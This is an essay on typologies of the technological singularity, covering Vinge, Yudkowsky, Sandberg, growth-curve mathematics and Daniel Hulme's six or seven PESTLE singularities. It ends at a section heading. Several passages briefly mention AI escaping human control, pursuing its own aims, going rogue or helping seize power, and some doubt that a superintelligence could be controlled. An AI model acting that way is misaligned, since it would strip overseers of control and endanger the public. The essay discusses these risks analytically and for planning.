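# Types of AI singularity scenario and what each means for planning

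## What "singularity" means and what a typology is for

In writing about the future, a singularity is a predicted break in history after which existing trends and rules stop being a guide. Used alone, the word nearly always means the technological singularity, the break that would come if artificial intelligence (AI) surpassed humans. The term comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity goes to infinity or a theory stops giving usable answers, as general relativity does at the centre of a black hole. Futurists borrowed the idea of a theory failing, mostly without the idea of infinity.

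Beyond that, they agree on little. Some use the word for technical progress that keeps getting faster, others for the arrival of a mind better than any human one, and others for the date after which forecasting fails. The disagreement matters in practice because a ministry that expects decades of accelerating growth will prepare differently from one that expects a machine to surpass its designers within a month. Writers on the subject have therefore tried repeatedly to sort singularities into types.

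### From Ulam to Vinge

Discussions of the singularity usually start with the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster pace of technology and of changes in human life, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The sentence does not mention machines that think. Later writers tend to attribute its wording to von Neumann himself. In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, for example, the futurist David Wood introduces it with "Here's what he said". Ulam's text is weaker evidence for that attribution, because he put quotation marks around von Neumann's preceding remark, about how the interests of humanity may change, but gave the singularity sentence without them, as his own summary of the conversation.

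The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the ideas of an ultraintelligent machine and an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An intelligence explosion would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did. Present-day writers mostly use the term superintelligence instead, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly all fields. They still use "intelligence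 explosion" for the fast growth in AI ability that results when AI does the work of improving AI.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, joined Ulam's word to Good's argument. In a 1983 magazine piece he compared the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. Ten years later, in a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave the idea the form in which most people have met it. Technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence, and at that point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He saw four ways to get there:

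1. Engineers build computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
3. Interfaces between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

The first three depend largely on hardware, and Vinge based his date on its steady progress. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. About four years of that window are left. He also distinguished his meaning from the one in Ulam's obituary of von Neumann, where he thought von Neumann was still considering normal progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and thought that without it people would only get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

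He considered in some detail how he could be wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the machines of 1992 could be ten billion times less powerful than a brain. Hardware performance would then level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed to keep improving it. The period would look like a golden age, but there would be no further progress.

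### Typologies, scenarios and forecasts

Vinge's paper contains three kinds of statement, and much confusion in this field comes from mistaking one for another. His account of the flattening curves is a scenario, a description of events that could happen, with no claim that they will. His window from 2005 to 2030 is a forecast, because it commits him to when something will happen and how surprised he would be if he were wrong. His list of four routes is a typology, which divides possible cases into kinds on stated grounds. A typology includes neither a sequence of events nor probabilities. People can write a scenario for each type or assign each a probability, but those are further steps that can go wrong even if the typology is sound.

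Four tests are enough to judge whether a typology is fit for planning:

1. It has one ground of division. Sorting vehicles into electric, diesel and red ones answers two questions at once.
2. It has no overlaps, so that a given case falls under one type only.
3. It has no gaps, so that every case has a place, including the case in which nothing much happens.
4. The types differ in what one should do about them.

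Logicians have long expected any classification to meet the first three requirements. The fourth comes from using this one for planning. A planner can treat two futures as one if they call for the same preparations, however different they would be to live in.

Vinge's four routes do fairly well on these tests. They are classified by how superhuman intelligence arises. They overlap, because a population wired closely into the internet fits both the second route and the third. As a list of futures they would also have a gap, since none covers the golden age in which superhuman intelligence never arises. They may also pass the fourth test. One of Vinge's informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individual humans would create a rather sinister elite, and Vinge himself suspected that a creature built from scratch might be more benign than one whose ancestors went through millions of years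 of deadly competition. If that is right, a regulator would worry about access and inequality on one route and about the machine's own aims on another.

Overlaps like this can often be fixed. They usually mean that the author has combined two questions, and asking them separately gives two clean divisions that can form the rows and columns of a grid.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

By the 2000s, people were using "singularity" in so many ways that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, classified the people using the word rather than the futures they described. His 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research group that supported his work, divides them into three schools, each with a modest "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim".

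Accelerating Change is the school of the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up because advances help produce further advances, so people underestimate what is coming when they expect about as much change as they have already lived through. Its strong claim adds that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

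Yudkowsky calls Vinge's school the Event Horizon, after the boundary around a black hole beyond which no signal can return. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from the present and be stranger than most science fiction. In the strong version, you would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman intelligence to know what it would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable.

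Good and Yudkowsky himself belong to the Intelligence Explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that makes smarter minds creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. On this view, progress starts to run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it.

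The three core claims are compatible, and each lends the others some support. If technology accelerates, it will improve on human intelligence sooner. Improved intelligence then speeds up technology further, and a world in which minds unlike ours do the inventing is likely to be strange. This reasoning doesn't require that progress follow a smooth curve, that we be totally ignorant of what comes next, or that self-improvement become a runaway process.

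The strong claims do require those things, and they contradict one another. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who extends Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions for 2099. This contradicts the strong Event Horizon, which rules out predicting what such minds will bring about. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion, because a curve fitted to the work of human engineers will be far too slow once faster minds take over. Yudkowsky does not spell out that the strong Intelligence Explosion also contradicts the strong Event Horizon, since it predicts a rapid ascent to superintelligence during a period that, according to the Event Horizon, cannot be predicted.

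The strong version of each claim would lead a planner to do something different. Under Accelerating Change, the planner can draw up a schedule. Under the Intelligence Explosion, all preparation has to be finished before the self-improvement loop closes, because there will be no time afterwards. Under the Event Horizon, there is apparently nothing to prepare for beyond the horizon.

The schools therefore pass the fourth test, but they fail the first, because one concerns the shape of a curve, another what observers can know, and another a mechanism. This is less serious than it sounds, because Yudkowsky was classifying arguments. He wanted each school to have separate premises and conclusions, and he rejected definitions that didn't. An old FAQ from the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, had defined the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it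 starts to slow. Yudkowsky asked in reply what would follow from that, and why the moment would be interesting apart from its definition.

### Sandberg's nine definitions

Three years later, Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, listed nine meanings of "singularity" found in the literature and gave each a letter. The list below groups them by what changes.

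| What changes | Definition | Meaning | Proponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Growth | B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Gary Flake |
| Growth | G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis changes the dynamics | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West |
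| Growth | H. Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the point where it stops speeding up and starts to slow | Extropian FAQ, Theodore Modis |
| Growth | I. Infinite progress | The rate of progress reaches infinity in finite time | Few, if any |
| Intelligence | C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
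| Intelligence | D. Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates smarter-than-human minds | Singularity Institute |
| Knowledge | E. Prediction horizon | Nobody can predict the future from present knowledge and experience | Vernor Vinge |
| Organisation | F. Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation, for instance when posthumans or AI succeed humanity | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen |

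Sandberg picks out three major clusters, which are the same as Yudkowsky's schools: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. The rest of his list matters mainly because it includes breaks that need no AI, such as the complexity disaster, and one break, the inflexion point, after which life gets calmer.

Sandberg's nine definitions would work very badly as a division of possible futures because they overlap. Definition C describes a process and D describes its product, and he files Robin Hanson's account of the economy's leaps from hunting to farming to industry under A, F and H. But his aim was to separate the senses of a word, and he says that many writers, including Vinge, use several of them together.

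Careful definitions do not settle which type the world is heading for. Modis, a critic of accelerating change, collected evolutionary turning points from several sources and found that they best fitted an S-shaped curve, with the present about halfway along it. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major shifts was doubling every decade. Both readings are possible because the lower half of an S-curve looks much like an exponential. Sandberg adds that people who already believe in a certain kind of singularity are more likely to try fitting models that contain one.

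Combining several meanings in one definition causes a different problem. Wood identifies the singularity with the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. His definition has four requirements: a radical discontinuity in human history, AI comprehensively more intelligent than humans as the trigger, a transition of at most about a decade, and outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. If the first three were met but someone had roughly predicted the outcome, the event would not count as a singularity, even though people living through it would want a word for it. Wood's definition is still much stricter than the usage at Singularity University, a training organisation, where he reports that the term covers little more than the kind of disruption digital photography brought to film.

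Sandberg also briefly draws two distinctions that may be more useful for planning than the list of nine definitions. A singularity can be local, when a single entity or small group suddenly gains capability, or global, when the whole economy evolves. It can also be fast or slow, and he names four timescales: those of computers, hardware development, human lives and history. Each distinction rests on a single criterion, and either can apply to most of the definitions. Used together, they separate situations that call for quite different work. A local singularity on computer timescales would leave outsiders with only the preparations they had already made, whereas a global one on historical timescales would give legislatures time to debate, make mistakes and try again.

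### A curve that reaches infinity

The mathematical sense of the word survives in definition I, and it has given sceptics an easy objection. Nothing in nature becomes infinite, so a theory that predicts infinity must be false. The equation behind the dispute is simple enough to work through:

X' = gX^φ

X is the stock of knowledge or technology, X' is the amount it grows per year, and g sets the general pace. The exponent φ (phi) measures how much the existing stock helps to produce more. Doubling the stock doubles the yearly addition if φ is 1, less than doubles it if φ is below 1, and more than doubles it if φ is above 1. Economists call the last case increasing returns.

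Take X = 1 at the start and g = 0.05, so that growth begins at 5% a year whatever φ is.

| Years | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 30 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 39 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 40 | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |

Doubling times explain the last column. With φ = 1, every doubling takes just under 14 years. With φ = 1.5, the first takes 11.7 years, the second 8.3 and the third 5.9, with each doubling taking about 71% as long as the one before. Infinitely many of these shrinking intervals add up to a finite total of 40 years.

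For φ above 1, the curve reaches infinity after 1/((φ − 1)g) years. With g fixed at 0.05, that is 40 years for φ = 1.5, 80 for φ = 1.25 and 200 for φ = 1.1. After 40 years the φ = 1.1 curve has reached 9.3, not far from the 7.4 of plain exponential growth, and real data are noisy enough to hide such a gap. A date read off a fitted curve of this kind therefore depends on a value of φ that the early data can hardly pin down. Small changes in the form of the equation matter too. Sandberg shows that multiplying exponential growth by one plus the logarithm of X gives extremely fast but always finite growth, while squaring the logarithm produces a true singularity.

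The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen treated the infinity as a reason to rule such curves out. They argued that a plausible history of knowledge never reaches infinity in finite time, which excludes every φ above 1. They also argued that it never falls to zero in finite time when traced backwards, which excludes every φ below 1 (the φ = 0.5 curve in the example hits zero 40 years before the start). Only exponential growth, where φ = 1, meets both conditions.

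Sandberg answers that they ask too much of a model, because no abstract description of a complicated process has to hold for all time. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain singularities, and physicists keep using them, treating the infinity as a sign that the theory no longer applies there. A growth model's plausibility depends on how well it fits the past and present. Before the curve reaches infinity, something the model leaves out will probably become important. Sandberg quotes Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who say such points "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

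In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve of this family, in effect with φ = 2, to world population. Their paper's title gave the date when the curve reaches infinity as Friday, 13 November 2026. That date passed with a little over eight billion people alive. Several later researchers also found that the curve fitted the historical record well, but population stopped following it from about 1970. A change of regime did arrive, but it came half a century early and growth slowed. A fitted singularity is some evidence that a trend cannot continue unchanged, but it is poor evidence of when the change will come and no evidence of whether growth will then be faster or slower.

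### The argument that planning is futile

The strong Event Horizon claim threatens more than growth curves. If nothing after the singularity is open to prediction, then sorting futures into types is a parlour game. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. To predict exactly what an agent will do, one must be at least as capable as the agent.
2. After the singularity, agents more capable than any human will determine the course of events.
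3. So nobody can now predict anything about the course of events after the singularity.
4. Planning for a period requires predictions about that period.
5. So planning for the time after the singularity is futile.

Chess supports the first premise. Anyone who could foresee every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers therefore had to give up the ability to foresee its moves to build a player better than themselves. The entry *Vingean uncertainty* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety and mathematics, points out that the programmers still knew Deep Blue would try to win, and that they could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves.

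The argument fails at the third step, which goes from not knowing "exactly what an agent will do" to not knowing "anything about the course of events". In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the Read the Sequences site, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player trying to predict the next move will guess whatever looks best to him, whichever man is playing. His belief that Kasparov is better doesn't help him predict that move, but it lets him confidently expect the game to end in a position where Kasparov has won.

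That expectation about the result contains more than your predictions of individual moves, as a thought experiment from Arbital shows. Suppose that at each turn you write down how likely you think each of Deep Blue's legal moves is, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves by lottery with exactly those odds. Turn by turn, you expect the same moves from both players, but you expect very different results. A move you thought unlikely is bad news when Deep Blue makes it, because the move probably has a strength you missed, but good news when RandomBlue makes it, because the lottery has probably landed on a blunder.

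Chess makes prediction look easier than it would be with a superintelligence whose aims nobody knows, because the observer knows what Kasparov wants and that he is good enough to get it. Yudkowsky's other example depends on the same two facts. A passenger in a strange city cannot predict any of the turns his friend will take, but he expects to reach the airport because his friend wants to take him there and is able to. If he didn't know what his friend wanted, he couldn't predict where they would end up. Arbital's entry adds that people can recognise efficient means even when they don't know the goal. Someone who found a giant alien machine that gathered and distributed energy efficiently could infer that a capable designer had built it for some purpose, but not whether that purpose left any room for people. Prediction is also harder when there are rivals of equal strength. If Kasparov plays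 his equal, the spectator no longer knows who will win, only that he himself would lose to either player.

Vinge did not hold very firmly to the strong claim that the future beyond the singularity is unknowable. In 1993 he wrote of "an opaque wall across the future", but in the same essay he predicted that the world behind the wall would involve extremely high-bandwidth networking between minds. In *Singularity*, a post from a public debate over Vinge's ideas, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Vinge's refined phrase, "qualitatively less understandable", is hard to dispute but much too weak to support the argument's conclusion.

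The fourth premise also has a weakness, since much of the planning for a period happens before it begins. Wood compares the situation to a nuclear bomb triggered by the decay of a radioactive atom. Nobody can predict when it will go off, but the result will clearly be devastating, so the time to deal with it is now. Vinge thought the singularity was unavoidable if it was possible, but he also thought people were free to set its initial conditions, as a small push can decide how an avalanche starts. He added that it may not be clear what the right push is. Planners can't dismiss this part of the unpredictability argument, because someone who doesn't know what goals the strongest systems will have has little basis for choosing between early measures.

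Planners can do more with types defined by what people might learn or influence before the singularity, such as whose goals the most capable systems pursue, how many rivals of similar strength there are, and how long the transition lasts. Types defined by detailed events afterward are less useful because they require the kind of foresight that even Deep Blue's programmers lacked.

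## Singularities sorted by area of life

Daniel Hulme sorted singularities using a business-school checklist, whereas Yudkowsky and Sandberg studied what other writers meant by the word. Hulme founded Satalia, which builds AI for planning and logistics, and sold it to the marketing group WPP, where he is now chief AI officer. In the Super Data Science Podcast's *Superintelligence and the Six Singularities, with Dr. Daniel Hulme* (2024), he said he had heard of technological, economic and environmental singularities and noticed that all three adjectives belong to PESTLE, a checklist of the political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental factors that affect a firm. So he asked whether there was a "PESTLE of singularities", with a point under each heading that nobody can see beyond.

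Hulme found six singularities, largely because he used the PESTLE checklist, which has six headings. The older PEST checklist lacks the legal and environmental headings, so someone using it would have found four. STEEPLE adds an ethical heading to PESTLE. By January 2026, when AI Magazine (2026) interviewed him, Hulme was using STEEPLE and had seven.

Satalia's article *What is the "AI singularity?"* (2025) came in between. It describes what each of the six singularities might look like in 2045 and how businesses should prepare. It keeps Hulme's headings but changes most of the definitions.

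| Area | Hulme, August 2024 | Satalia, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Political | People either can or cannot authenticate what is true | AI systems propose and enact policy |
| Economic | Machines do the majority of human labour | AI makes goods and services nearly free |
| Social | Humanity cures death | People live far longer, healthier lives |
| Technological | Someone builds a machine a million times smarter than people | AI surpasses human intelligence |
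| Legal | Surveillance is everywhere, so those who run it can predict and influence behaviour | AI interprets, enforces and drafts law in real time |
| Environmental | Humanity either loses control of its ecosystem or gains it completely | AI becomes better than people at limiting environmental damage |

Either political singularity could easily happen without the other. Voters might lose the ability to tell real recordings from fakes while elected politicians went on governing, or an AI might set policy using data that everybody could verify. The two economic singularities could also happen separately, since one concerns wages and the other prices. Hulme connects them by arguing that goods get cheaper as producers need less labour, but people can lose their wages well before their food is free. His own definition follows that of his friend Calum Chace, a writer on AI, who uses "economic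 singularity" for the moment when the vast majority of people no longer have jobs (Chace, 2025). The environmental definition has also changed. In the slides for an undated talk, *Rethinking AI and its impact on marketing and humanity*, Hulme mentions uncontrollable ecological collapse but not the hopeful alternative.

How a company prepares for a "political singularity" depends on which definition it uses. Under the 2024 definition, it would want a reliable way to check that a video call from its chief executive is genuine. Hulme mentions that someone had recently used a deepfake of WPP's chief executive. Under the 2025 definition, it would want to know how an AI government might set tariffs.

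### The technological singularity

Hulme uses "technological singularity" in the familiar sense, to mean the arrival of superintelligence. He doesn't explain what would make one mind a million times smarter than another. He also describes it as the point when humans become the second most intelligent species on the planet, which is easier to work with because it only requires ranking species by intelligence.

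He follows I. J. Good's route there but adds dates. In 2024 he expected language models to reach the level of a professor by the end of the decade. He said people would naturally ask such a model to build an AI smarter than itself, and within minutes, days or weeks AIs might be creating ever smarter AIs. On that timeline, superintelligence could arrive as early as 2030. He said his colleagues in the field had once expected to wait 30 or 40 years and now thought 10 or 20 more likely. In a talk at a London club, published as The Culture Counter's *AI & Leadership* (2026), he put the figure at five years. A few months later, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Purposeful, Frugal and Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that he thought it could be as little as four.

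Hulme compares controlling a superintelligence to controlling a god, and doubts that anyone could do it. He puts more hope in giving it suitable values before it becomes powerful. Developers now mostly train a system and then patch whatever goes wrong. He would rather evolve AIs in environments where they survive only by cooperating and making sacrifices, so that those dispositions become part of their neural structure, as he believes happened with humans. He concedes that such an AI might still abandon its original values. Another difficulty is that evolution also produced deception and aggression, often in the same species that cooperate.

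### The end of ageing

Hulme defines the social singularity as "curing death", which overstates what he describes. He compares the body to a car that never breaks down because its owner keeps repairing the damage. AI would monitor the body, and tiny robots might eventually clean it out. But a person who never aged could still drown. With a constant one-in-a-thousand chance of dying each year, a person would live a thousand years on average. Hulme also told his London audience that he pays a company five dollars a week to freeze him if he dies too soon.

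He credits another name for this singularity, the "methuselarity", to the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey. De Grey's *Escape Velocity* (2004) responded to a radio debate between the biologist David Sinclair and the bioethicist Leon Kass. Sinclair thought fears about extreme lifespans were unfounded because medicine could extend life only modestly, by perhaps 30%. Kass replied that modest successes in science often lead to much larger ones, and de Grey agreed. On the escape-velocity argument, a treatment that doesn't cure ageing can still be enough if it keeps patients alive until a better one arrives. Once medicine adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, their expected death gets further away as they age.

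The threshold is a rate of progress, and people could cross it without knowing, because whether a 60-year-old has "escaped" depends on treatments that nobody has invented yet. Hulme asks what would happen when people *realise* that some of them won't have to die, and how that would change education and relationships. Those effects would begin when enough people believed it, whether or not they were right. Petr Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a social break caused by the expectation of superhuman AI, and the name "anticipatory social singularity" distinguishes this from Hulme's meaning.

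Recent mortality trends show little sign of escape velocity. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, a January 2026 study, reports that gains in life expectancy have slowed, with particular concern about Western Europe. It also finds grounds for optimism. Parts of Spain, northern Italy and Switzerland are still improving, and people who thought in the 1960s that progress had run out were wrong, because advances against heart disease followed. Human lifespans have also repeatedly passed limits that earlier researchers proposed for seemingly sound reasons. Further gains are therefore plausible, but this is far from adding a year of life every year. The case for the social singularity depends almost entirely on AI making medicine advance at an unprecedented pace.

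In Satalia's much less demanding version, employees live to 120, change careers at 75 and work alongside four other generations. That would be a big change for a personnel department, but if it came gradually, it would be a trend rather than a break, and the department could follow it year by year.

### Who can predict whom

The term "legal singularity" is older than Hulme's list and first meant something else. Benjamin Alarie, a law professor at the University of Toronto, used it in *The Path of the Law* (2016) for the point at which the law becomes completely specified. His example was tax law, much of which now relies on broad standards that courts apply after the event, so a taxpayer may not learn for years whether an arrangement was lawful. Alarie expects complex rules to replace these standards, and people could query the rules before they act. The rules would become more complete as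 data and prediction improved, until tax law, and eventually all law, reached a rough equilibrium both in what it is and in what it ought to be.

Ben Alarie developed the idea of a legal singularity with his colleague Abdi Aidid in a 2023 book. Alarie had co-founded a company, Blue J, whose software predicts how courts will decide. Chace reports in *Ben Alarie* that the software is right more than 90% of the time. If predictions became good enough, no case would reach court because both sides would know who was going to win. But Chace also reports that Alarie doesn't expect the law ever to become fully predictable. In an interview for the University of Toronto's *The Legal Singularity*, Alarie called the legal singularity an ongoing process of improvement rather than a final destination. If so, it is hard to see why it should count as a singularity, because a process that keeps getting closer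 to a limit has no date after which the old rules stop being a guide.

Alarie's legal singularity would let citizens predict what the courts will do, whereas Hulme's would let whoever runs the surveillance predict what citizens will do. Hulme compares his to the film *Minority Report*, in which the police arrest people before they commit their crimes, and says that firms such as WPP already work on understanding and influencing perception. Alarie's version offers security against arbitrary power, but Hulme's could give a state or company more of that power than any has had. The two could also arrive together, and a government with both fully specified law and complete surveillance could enforce every rule automatically. Satalia imagines something close to this for 2045, with systems that monitor everything from workplace compliance to personal consent and impose sanctions without human intervention.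 Chace calls the hopeful version of AI lawmaking a "legislators' singularity", in which AI helps politicians adjust laws in real time. In his "dark version" of the legal singularity, AI controls everybody on behalf of an autocrat or for its own reasons.

Markou (2026), in *Engineered Autopoiesis*, criticizes even Alarie's benign version. He accepts that courts are slow and expensive, and that poorer people suffer most from this, but denies that the remedy is to remove uncertainty. He argues that law adapts because judges have to decide how an old category applies to facts nobody foresaw, and sometimes change the category by applying it. Software trained on past judgments can learn how courts correct their errors, but not how they break with precedent. Markou quotes the researcher Reuben Binns, who says that a new ruling can overturn many old ones, while a new data point is only one more among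 thousands.

That contrast fits a statistical model trained on old cases better than it fits a language model, which can read yesterday's ruling and apply it today. Markou's other argument doesn't depend on the technology. He says discretion would survive but move from judges to the people who choose the training data, set the thresholds and decide how to handle exceptions. It is much harder for a litigant to appeal against a threshold that a supplier chose during procurement than against a judge's published reasons. Markou concludes that such a system would keep the vocabulary of law but would no longer be law. Even if that goes too far, a justice ministry that wanted Alarie's predictability would have to make those technical choices public and open to challenge before it bought the system.

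### Machines that can suffer

Hulme's seventh singularity, the ethical one, comes when machines gain consciousness and deserve moral consideration. But he also says, on the same page of AI Magazine, that there is "no such thing as AI ethics". He argues that ethics concerns intentions, which people have and present AI systems lack, so ethical complaints about AI today are complaints about its users. In his London talk he admitted that he contradicts himself, because a question such as whether we may switch off a conscious machine does concern the machine.

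The definition combines awareness of one's surroundings with the ability to feel pain, but a machine might have the first without the second. Most arguments for protecting animals depend on pain. Hulme seems to have moved towards this view, saying by February 2026 that the important question is what it means for a machine to suffer. He fears "mind crime", a term he credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which people create suffering machines without realising it, possibly in enormous numbers. He thinks people will probably have to consider giving such machines rights at some point.

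People could also make the opposite mistake and protect machines that feel nothing. Hulme said in the same talk that 67% of the population already believe language models are conscious, but he gave no source for the number. Planners have to weigh both errors without an agreed test for either. The ethical singularity is also the only one of the seven that could happen without anybody noticing, and its timing is unclear. AI Magazine reports that Hulme regards consciousness as something like a colour wheel, with segments for language, planning, feeling and self-awareness, and the Cambridge summary describes it as a spectrum. If a machine can be partly conscious, there may be no single moment when the ethical singularity happens.

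Hulme founded a company, Conscium, to study machine consciousness, partly because he suspects that a conscious superintelligence would be safer than a "zombie" one that pursued its goal without feeling anything for those it hurt. If he is right, a ban on conscious machines would prevent mind crime but make the technological singularity more dangerous. He presents his view as a hypothesis, and human behavior is evidence against it, since people are conscious and know that pigs can suffer, yet this has done little to improve how they treat pigs.

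### What Satalia tells businesses to do

Satalia's article contains 34 pieces of advice across its six types of singularity. The table condenses them and separates advice specific to one type from advice repeated in similar form under others. A digital twin is a computer model of a real system, such as a supply chain, that a firm can experiment on.

| Type | Measures particular to it | Measures that recur elsewhere |
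|---|---|---|
| Political | Teach executives how AI reaches its conclusions | Simulate new laws; stress-test a digital twin of the supply chain; make AI explainable; join industry working groups |
| Environmental | Electrify vehicles; replan deliveries; publish machine-readable sustainability data | Audit the supply chain; simulate policy changes; work with policy bodies |
| Social | Offer flexible career paths; group customers by interests, not age | Model the workforce; help shape policy on retirement and reskilling |
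| Technological | Improve the interfaces between staff and AI; let AI propose prototypes; prepare for systems that go rogue | Make AI explainable; model scenarios; join legal and philosophical debates |
| Legal | Give users real-time control of their data; build compliance into systems | Map data flows; simulate new laws; set up ethics reviews; work on law reform |
| Economic | Rethink what the firm offers; test adaptive pricing; add social purpose to performance targets | Audit for inefficiency |

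Some form of modelling or simulation and participation in rule-making each appear under five of the six types. Audits or similar mapping exercises appear under three, and explainability under two. The advice to simulate a change in the law is nearly the same under the political, environmental and legal headings.

Satalia sells this kind of work, and the article closes by inviting readers to speak to one of its advisers. In his London talk, Hulme described planning delivery routes for Tesco and assigning 5,000 auditors to jobs at PwC, and he urged companies to build digital twins of their supply chains and workforces. His firm's commercial interest doesn't make the advice bad, and a measure that helps in five futures may be a better purchase than one that helps in only one. But a firm could have picked most of the recurring measures without hearing of any singularity. Satalia more or less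 admits this near the end of the article, where it says "you don't need to plan for a specific brand of AI singularity".

The omissions are more revealing. The political section mentions deepfakes, but none of its recommendations would help a finance department detect one. The economic section raises the question of where profit will come from when goods are nearly free, but it has nothing for a shop whose customers have lost their wages while goods still cost money. Hulme himself fears social unrest in that future. The technological section recommends guardrails and fallback mechanisms for an AI that misbehaves. These are sensible for the software a company can buy today, but they don't fit well with the belief of Satalia's chief executive that nobody could control a superintelligence.

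### One singularity or five

Hulme's list does not fully meet the first of the four tests for a typology. Every heading names an area of life, but the technological singularity is an event that could transform all the other areas, and the ethical one concerns what people owe to a new kind of being. The overlaps between headings are a clearer problem. In Satalia's version, AI sets or enforces rules under the political, environmental and legal headings. In Hulme's, manipulating what people believe could count as political or legal. The list also has gaps. It has no military heading, for instance, and no place for a future in which AI improves for decades without a sudden break in any area.

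The types only partly pass the fourth test, which is whether they call for different action. Universal surveillance and an end to ageing clearly require different preparations. But Hulme's political and environmental types each include two opposite outcomes. Taken literally, a point where people "either can or can't" establish the truth has always existed, so he presumably means the point at which the matter is settled one way or the other. Even then, a government would prepare very differently for losing control of the planet's ecosystems than for gaining it. Hulme defends the two-sided definitions as a way to show people the boundaries of what could happen without predicting the outcome. That is a reasonable aim for a talk, but a planner would have to split both types in two before using them.

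Suppose that one superintelligence takes over most paid work, rewrites the law and ends ageing, all within five years. Under Hulme's 2024 definitions, this counts as three singularities: technological, economic and social. Rewriting the law doesn't add a fourth, because his legal singularity requires surveillance. Under Satalia's definitions, there could be five if goods also became nearly free, because an AI that rewrites the law fits both the political and the legal definitions. It would be strange for the number of breaks in history to depend on whose definitions we use, and people living through those five years would probably describe a single event that changed everything else.

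One could therefore object that most types on the list are effects of a single cause. Hulme's interviewer assumed this when he introduced the six as things superintelligence is expected to "unleash". The summary of an earlier interview, More Intelligent Tomorrow's *Anticipating the Singularity*, likewise suggests that an AI singularity could help bring about the economic one through advances in fields such as medicine and farming.

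The objection holds for the imagined case but not for the list in general. Hulme told the Super Data Science Podcast that we may already be living in some of the singularities, and by 2026 he thought this was arguably true of the political one, even though superintelligence had not caused it. Ecosystems can collapse without any AI at all. Machines may be able to take over most jobs without surpassing the best humans in nearly all fields, and since Hulme treats intelligence and consciousness as separate, a fairly stupid machine might be able to suffer. Superintelligence also doesn't guarantee the other singularities. Hulme jokes that it may "bugger off to a different dimension", in which case people would still have jobs and would still be mortal.

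The list works better as a checklist of effects, which is how businesses use PESTLE, than as a set of alternative futures. A planner can take a scenario defined on other grounds, such as how fast AI improves or who controls it, and go through the headings one at a time. The futurist Ross Dawson takes a similar approach in *The Six Facets of the Singularity*, where he offers six facets of one disputed idea as a common frame for discussion. He warns that some of them fit together while others contradict each other.

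The warning applies to Hulme's headings too, because preparations that make sense under one can fail when another effect arrives at the same time. If people live to 120, the obvious response is to let them work longer. Satalia therefore recommends career paths that keep people learning new skills into old age, and a pensions ministry would raise the retirement age. Both plans assume that there will be jobs for people of 75, which won't be true if the economic singularity has already happened.

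## Political singularity

Hulme and Satalia use "political singularity" for two different events, and recent writers on AI risk describe two more that fit the name at least as well. Each of the four would be a break in how a society establishes what is true or who decides:

- People lose any shared means of telling what is true.
- Governments hand public decisions to AI.
- A small group uses AI to seize power.
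- People gradually lose influence over institutions, without anyone setting out to take it from them.

Any of these could happen without the others. A dictator who took power with AI might, for instance, keep perfectly honest archives.

### Losing a shared test of truth

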